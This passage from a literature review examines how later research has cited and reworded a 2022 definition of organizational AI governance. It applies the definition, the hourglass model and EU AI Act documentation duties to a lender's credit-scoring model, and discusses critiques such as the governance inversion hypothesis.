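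### One duty in all three layers

The duty to draw up technical documentation shows how the layers would work together. If the lender trains the scoring model itself, then under the Act it is both the system's provider and its deployer (the organization that uses the system).

Article 11 of the Act, which sits in the model's environmental layer, requires the provider of a high-risk system to document how the system meets the Act's requirements, clearly enough for the authorities to check. An annex lists the minimum contents of this documentation. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission has to create. The Omnibus extends this option to firms somewhat above the usual size limit, which might include a mid-sized lender.

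In the organizational layer, the lender's managers decide who will produce the documentation and give them the time and training they need. At this level, the Act's *Article 17*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system with written policies and procedures, including "a strategy for regulatory compliance". The model's organizational layer lacks this legal theme.

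If EU financial law already regulates the lender's internal governance, the lender can meet most of this duty by following those rules, according to the European Commission's *Article 17*. The exceptions are risk management, monitoring after launch and reporting serious incidents. Such exemptions are meant to avoid overlaps, according to a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Mäntymäki and colleagues had already argued for avoiding overlaps in the definition paper, where they called for "parsimonious" governance.

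In the AI system layer, the work divides into tasks. The lender identifies the laws that apply (T60), and its legal department works out what they mean for the design (T61). The team then records the model's intended use (T3), performance targets (T7), data sources (T31) and risks (T41). The register keeps these records under the system's identifier (T1). Before launch, the legal department assesses compliance (T65) and the system owner reviews all the documents (T13). Mäntymäki and colleagues write that the owner "must" ensure the legal assessment happens, whereas elsewhere they usually write "should".

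No task includes assembling these records into the file the Act requires, so the lender would have to add that step. The register makes the step easier and lets managers see which systems still lack documents. For this duty, the hourglass model works well as a plan for producing the necessary information, but a lender could not use it as a compliance checklist.

### The governance inversion argument

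The model assumes that an organization can turn outside rules into control over its AI systems. But in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026), Victor Frimpong, a lecturer at SBS Swiss Business School, hypothesizes that regulatory pressure may expand the visible structures of governance, such as committees and policies, while weakening an organization's actual ability to change or stop an AI system.

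Institutional theorists had long argued that organizations adopt formal structures to appear legitimate and then carry on much as before. Frimpong goes further and argues that the structures themselves reduce control, through four mechanisms:

- **Fragmented authority:** responsibility spreads across departments. In AI lending, technology teams run the infrastructure, compliance staff interpret the regulations, lawyers manage liability, data staff oversee the datasets, and operational managers act on the results.
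- **Symbolic governance:** the organization sets up bodies that look responsible but have no power, such as an ethics committee without a veto.
- **Externalized control:** vendors control the systems for which the organization remains accountable.
- **Authority paralysis:** reviews take time, and people who fear liability or are unsure of their powers hesitate to act.

The hourglass model is partly open to this criticism. Suppose monitoring shows that the lender's scoring model refuses one group far more often than another. The algorithm owner runs the monitoring (T29), but the system owner has to start the response. Mäntymäki and colleagues also want legal and ethical experts to take part in bias reviews. Each handover could delay a decision while the model keeps refusing applicants. Under the tasks, the system owner must "initiate appropriate measures", but nobody is expressly given the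 power to suspend a system at once.

Under the hourglass model, each system has one owner, who should have "adequate authority and resources". Frimpong similarly recommends clear ownership, clear routes for escalating problems, and concentrated veto power. A lender that gave the owner of its AI system an explicit right to suspend it would satisfy both recommendations.

Frimpong describes the paper as theory-building, calls its six propositions exploratory, and tests no causal relationship. The main empirical support for the argument is an earlier study by Frimpong and Botchey, cited as evidence that many AI governance roles are advisory and poorly established. That would show that governance is weak, but not that regulation weakened it.

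The third mechanism is the least convincing as an effect of regulation. Organizations have other reasons to depend on AI vendors, such as cost and a lack of expertise, and Frimpong's formal proposition links the loss of control to that dependence without mentioning regulatory pressure. Regulation can also increase an organization's control. The Act requires a written agreement with suppliers, which should give a lender more access to a vendor's model than it might have obtained alone. Frimpong calls for stricter rules on vendor transparency, so the argument applies better to rules that require paperwork than to regulation in general.

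Frimpong expects the effect to be strongest where AI systems are complex, dependence on vendors is high and internal authority is weak. No one can yet know how the Act's high-risk duties will affect lenders, because those duties do not apply until December 2027. Until then, researchers can record how long lenders take to suspend a faulty model and who can order it. If lenders have more committees after that date and also take longer to act, Frimpong's hypothesis will have its first real support.

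## How later research has used and changed the definition

Scinapse, a search engine for academic papers, lists 71 citations of "Defining Organizational AI Governance" but does not date the count. Some citing papers quote the definition, some reword it, and others cite the paper only in passing, as one of several sources or as support for a related idea.

*AI governance* (Birkstedt, Minkkinen and colleagues, 2023) and *Implementing AI Governance* (Khan, Minkkinen and colleagues, 2026) both quote the definition in full. Everyone on both teams works at the University of Turku, and three of the definition's four authors are on both. These two quotations therefore show only that its authors still endorse it, though someone elsewhere has probably quoted it too.

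### Rewording and passing citation outside Turku

Researchers at the University of Jyväskylä, also in Finland, use the paper more loosely. For *Strategic Embedding of Responsible AI*, Tomminen, Leppäniemi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 44 senior professionals about AI in their organizations. They define responsible AI governance as the structures, processes and practices by which an organization steers and checks its "responsible use" of AI. They credit this definition jointly to Mäntymäki and colleagues and two other works. It omits the rules and tools in the 2022 definition and replaces the clauses on strategy, law and ethics with the word "responsible", so it does not explicitly include obeying the law.

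Elsewhere in the article, Tomminen and colleagues cite the 2022 paper in passing. They name it in their introduction as one of three examples of research on responsible AI governance. They also cite it for the idea that governance concerns how an organization distributes authority and accountability, an idea the 2022 paper discusses mainly under IT governance.

In their discussion section, they group the 2022 paper with research on ethical principles and accountability, and present their finding that organizations build governance into their strategy as an extension of that research. Alignment with strategy was already the first requirement in the 2022 definition, but the interviews add some detail about how managers go about it. One director said that external partners made AI harder to manage because part of the process took place outside the company, and a consultant described having one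 AI agent check an email that another had written. Because the interviews are its only data, the study records how managers describe their governance and doesn't measure how well it works.

Batool, Zowghi and Bano (2024), of the Australian research agency CSIRO's Data61, stay much closer to the original. Their *Responsible AI Governance* is the preprint of a literature review that the journal *AI and Ethics* published in 2025. They describe AI governance as "regulations, methods, procedures, and technological mechanisms" that "guarantee" that an organization's use of AI fits its "strategies, goals, and principles", as well as the law and the organization's ethical principles. This is the 2022 definition with synonyms, but in the preprint they credit it to the hourglass paper, which the Turku team posted about three months after the definition appeared. A citation count for the definition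 paper therefore misses at least one close use of the definition.

Some of the synonyms change the meaning. "Regulations" suggests state laws, whereas the original "rules" clearly included a company's own. "Guarantee" is stronger than "ensure", and even "ensure" was hard to reconcile with AI systems whose performance is statistical. Batool and colleagues probably intended neither change, since they use the definition only as background and do not comment on its wording.

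Their own analysis is more useful for judging what the definition lacks. They screened 2,918 papers from 2013 to 2023, selected 61, and checked whether each one said who governs AI, what they govern, when in the development life cycle they do it, and how. The 2022 definition covers what, when and how, but not who. Only five of the 61 papers answered all four questions, and one of those five assigns responsibility to "multiple parties" without naming them. Eleven papers said who should govern, while 20 explained only how.

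### The 2023 review and its two working definitions

In 2022, Mäntymäki and colleagues wrote that few people had tried to define AI governance, but they did not document a search. Birkstedt and colleagues later searched three databases for work published between 2010 and 2021 and found 1,071 articles. They kept 82 after screening and added 15 by following up references and later citations. Two of the authors then scored these 97 articles for quality out of ten, and the team kept the 68 that scored at least five. Up to two points depended on citations and the h-index, a measure of citation impact. This favors established work in a field that was only a few years old.

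Of the 68 articles, 61 were conceptual, four were literature reviews and three were empirical. Few defined AI governance explicitly. Birkstedt and colleagues reproduce passages from five that describe it, mostly in terms of public policy, ethics or the value that AI provides. In one, Perry and Uuk describe AI governance as the study of how humanity can best "navigate the transition to advanced AI systems". This description offers little help to an organization that uses AI, such as a bank with a lending model.

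The review therefore supports the 2022 claim, but its five passages do not include the definition by Schneider and colleagues, which is the closest forerunner of the Turku definition. This is probably because their paper was still a preprint when Birkstedt and colleagues ran their searches.

In the body of their article, Birkstedt and colleagues adopt the 2022 definition word for word as their working definition. Their abstract instead defines AI governance as "a system of rules, practices and processes" that keeps an organization's use of AI in line with its strategy, goals and values, and "complete with" legal requirements, ethical principles and stakeholder requirements. "Complete with" looks like a slip for "complies with". They do not mention the difference between the two definitions. They revised the manuscript three times, so one of the definitions may be left over from an earlier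 draft.

The abstract gives a different definition, whether by accident or not, and many people read only the abstract. It leaves out technological tools, which returns the list of elements to the one used by Schneider and colleagues. The omission matters little in practice, because a test for bias can count as part of a process, but it removes an element that the Turku team added on purpose.

The stakeholder clause matters more, because under the 2022 definition the requirements of people affected by an AI system count only if the law or the organization's chosen principles include them. The abstract's version makes those requirements a separate condition. That would help loan applicants whom a lender rejects, but the review's list of stakeholders also includes managers, developers, insurers, auditors and the media. If investors want a more accurate model and applicants want one that staff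 can explain, the lender cannot satisfy both, and the definition does not specify whose requirements come first.

The abstract also drops the phrase "followed by the organization" after the ethical principles. Without that phrase, an organization could not satisfy the ethical clause just by choosing weak principles, but it also would not know which principles to satisfy.

Birkstedt and colleagues sorted the literature into four themes: technology, stakeholders and context, regulation, and processes. They find "strikingly similar elements" in the 2022 definition, but the match is weaker than this suggests. They match stakeholders to the clause on ethical principles, although earlier in the article they discuss such principles as soft regulation. The 2022 definition does not mention stakeholders, so the abstract's version fits this theme better. The similarity is also not independent support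 for the definition, because three of the review's four authors had helped to write it and the two journals received the manuscripts only five weeks apart.

The review also slightly changes how AI governance relates to older forms of governance. Mäntymäki and colleagues had called it a subset of IT governance, but Birkstedt and colleagues call it a complement to IT and data governance because it includes ethics guidelines and broad impact assessments that traditional IT governance lacks. They were surprised to find almost no IT governance perspectives in their sample, and suggest that their own focus on ethics may partly explain this.

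Birkstedt and colleagues propose that practitioners set up an AI oversight unit, comparable to the data protection officer that EU law requires many organizations to appoint. The unit would oversee governance processes, organize training and be the first point of contact for problems. This partly answers the question of who governs, but the unit's role is to enable, oversee and advise, without the power to stop a system.

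### Academic research and practice documents

Khan and colleagues returned to the 2022 wording in a paper for the European Conference on Information Systems in June 2026. Their quotation includes technological tools and has no stakeholder clause. They changed only the order of a few words and do not discuss the version in the 2023 abstract.

Their study compares academic research with "grey literature", meaning documents that organizations publish outside academic journals. They searched 11 leading information systems journals and the proceedings of two conferences for empirical studies from January 2022 to March 2025. The search returned 1,501 papers, of which 38 met their criteria, and they added ten more by following up references. For the grey literature, experts helped them choose 26 organizations, including standards bodies, consultancies and think tanks. These organizations had published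 292 documents on AI governance, of which Khan and colleagues kept 27.

They found that academic authors more often start from principles, such as privacy and accountability, and connect them to particular methods. For example, a study may present differential privacy as a way to uphold the principle of privacy. Differential privacy adds random noise to data or results so that nobody can single out an individual. The practice documents more often describe policies and controls, such as restrictions on who can use a model, without stating the principle behind them.

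Academic authors also write more about the time before deployment, when developers prepare data, test for bias and decide whether a model is ready. The practice documents deal more with monitoring, maintenance and correction after deployment. Khan and colleagues conclude that the two bodies of work complement each other, and advise organizations to draw on both.

The contrast is plausible, since companies that run AI systems have to deal with problems after launch, but the evidence for it is limited. Information systems is only one of the fields that study AI governance, and Khan and colleagues excluded practice documents with a purely legal or technical focus. They admit that they chose the practice documents more subjectively than the studies, and a single author did the coding. They describe the differences they found as matters of emphasis with many exceptions, but later call them "structural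 features" of how the two groups produce knowledge. A sample of 75 documents supports the first description better.

The 2022 definition covers both sides of this contrast, so an organization cannot use it to find where its governance is weak. A lender that tests its AI carefully before launch but barely monitors it afterwards could fit the definition as easily as one that does the opposite. Some of the practices are also hard to distinguish from ordinary IT governance. For example, Khan and colleagues list a daily database backup as a way of governing AI after deployment.

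### A definition based on kinds of practice

*Responsible artificial intelligence governance* (Papagiannidis, Mikalef and Conboy, 2025) defines its subject through structural, relational and procedural practices, categories already used in research on IT and data governance. Structural practices assign roles and decision rights, procedural practices set out how people make and check decisions, and relational practices help people communicate and work together. A lender might put someone in charge of its scoring model, regularly compare refusals across groups, and train loan officers and data scientists to discuss the results.

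The table compares this approach with the other definitions.

| Source | Means of governance | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Mäntymäki and colleagues | Rules, practices, processes, technological tools | Fit with strategy, objectives and values; legal compliance; the organization's own ethical principles |
| Birkstedt and colleagues, abstract only | Rules, practices, processes | Fit with strategy, objectives and values; legal compliance; ethical principles; stakeholders' requirements |
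| Batool and colleagues | Regulations, methods, procedures, technological mechanisms | Fit with strategies, goals and principles; legal compliance; the organization's own ethical principles |
| Tomminen and colleagues | Structures, processes, practices | Responsible use of AI |
| Papagiannidis and colleagues | Structural, relational and procedural practices | Responsible AI |

Roles and decision rights clearly belong in the structural category, whereas in the 2022 definition they have to fit under "system" or "rules". Papagiannidis and colleagues also treat the effects of governance as a separate part of their framework. This avoids the difficulty with the word "ensure", because under their framework a company can have governance that fails, and researchers can study why. However, the three categories do not mention the law or the organization's strategy, so a manager who wants to know what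 governance is for would learn more from the 2022 definition.

### Whether rules and processes are enough

All of these definitions begin with a list of things that an organization can set up. Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, argue that an organization can set up such things without governing its AI. They describe governance as continuing coordination among people who depend on one another and have limited knowledge. It includes policies and processes but is "not reducible to them". They do not cite the 2022 definition. They write about the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023. Many organizations know this framework, but few seem to have adopted it in earnest.

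Simons and Broniatowski tested the framework on a language model instead of on people. They gave GPT-5.5 the framework and told it to respond as one of four employees of a consumer lender: an enterprise executive, a line executive, a middle manager or the owner of an AI system. The system was either a model that scores the risk of a loan or a copilot, built on a large language model, that assists the staff who assess loan applications. Each simulated employee faced one of three problems:

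- a borderline refusal with a weak justification
- an apparent disparity affecting a legally protected group
- staff who had drifted from the intended workflow and relied too much on the system

Five runs of each of the 24 combinations produced 120 responses, which a language model then scored against a fixed set of criteria.

All 120 responses received full marks for turning the framework into work suited to the role and for identifying who was responsible for what. Fewer had "governance value", which required the work to be useful at other levels of the organization and to reach someone who could act on it. All 30 responses from enterprise executives met this standard, compared with 18 from line executives, six from middle managers and three from system owners. Only 22 of the 120 described a convincing way to reduce risk.

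Simons and Broniatowski limit their claims to the simulated responses, which are not evidence of how real lenders behave. The gap between roles is partly a result of the design, because the criteria reward a connection to authority and some roles have more authority than others. The underlying argument, that the people who see a problem may be unable to stop the system, is stronger than the numbers and is close to Frimpong's warning about governance bodies without power.

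The 2022 definition only partly fits this argument. Mäntymäki and colleagues chose the word "system" because they wanted the elements to work together, so a bias test whose results reach nobody would not meet their intent. But the definition does not explicitly require anyone to have the authority to act on the results. The hourglass model fits the argument better because it calls for system owners with adequate authority.

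On another point, the experiment's results support the 2022 wording. The NIST framework fully fitted the scoring model in all 60 responses about it, but fitted the copilot in only 33 of 60. A lender can monitor a scoring model's scores and thresholds, but much of the risk with a copilot comes from how employees rely on its suggestions and write up their decisions, so checking the model is not enough. In the 20 responses about the copilot and workflow drift, the framework fully fitted the situation in 16, but none received full credit for reducing risk. Under the definition by Mäntymäki and colleagues, governance applies to the organization's use of AI, which includes what employees do with a copilot. The comparison by Khan and colleagues covers only data, algorithms and models, so it is less suited to finding such problems.

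*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) found similar evidence in a startup with about ten people in development and related roles. The startup was already certified under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, so it had policies and procedures for AI. Jarvers, who was also the company's AI governance officer, presented 14 requirements drawn from the EU AI Act to eight colleagues in a 90-minute workshop. The participants saw value in requirements that helped users or their own development work, and some requirements matched what they already did. They regarded others, such as technical documentation, as box-ticking. One participant complained that the requirements "could mean everything and nothing".

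Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos cite the reviews by Birkstedt, Batool and Papagiannidis and their colleagues, but not the 2022 definition paper. Their study covers one willing company, tracks changes for eight weeks, and depends on what employees told a colleague who had a stake in the outcome. Even so, it shows that a company can have certified procedures while its developers see little purpose in some of the work those procedures are meant to govern. Four participants preferred to make and carry out decisions together with the governance officer, two wanted to be involved in carrying them out, and none wanted only to be informed.
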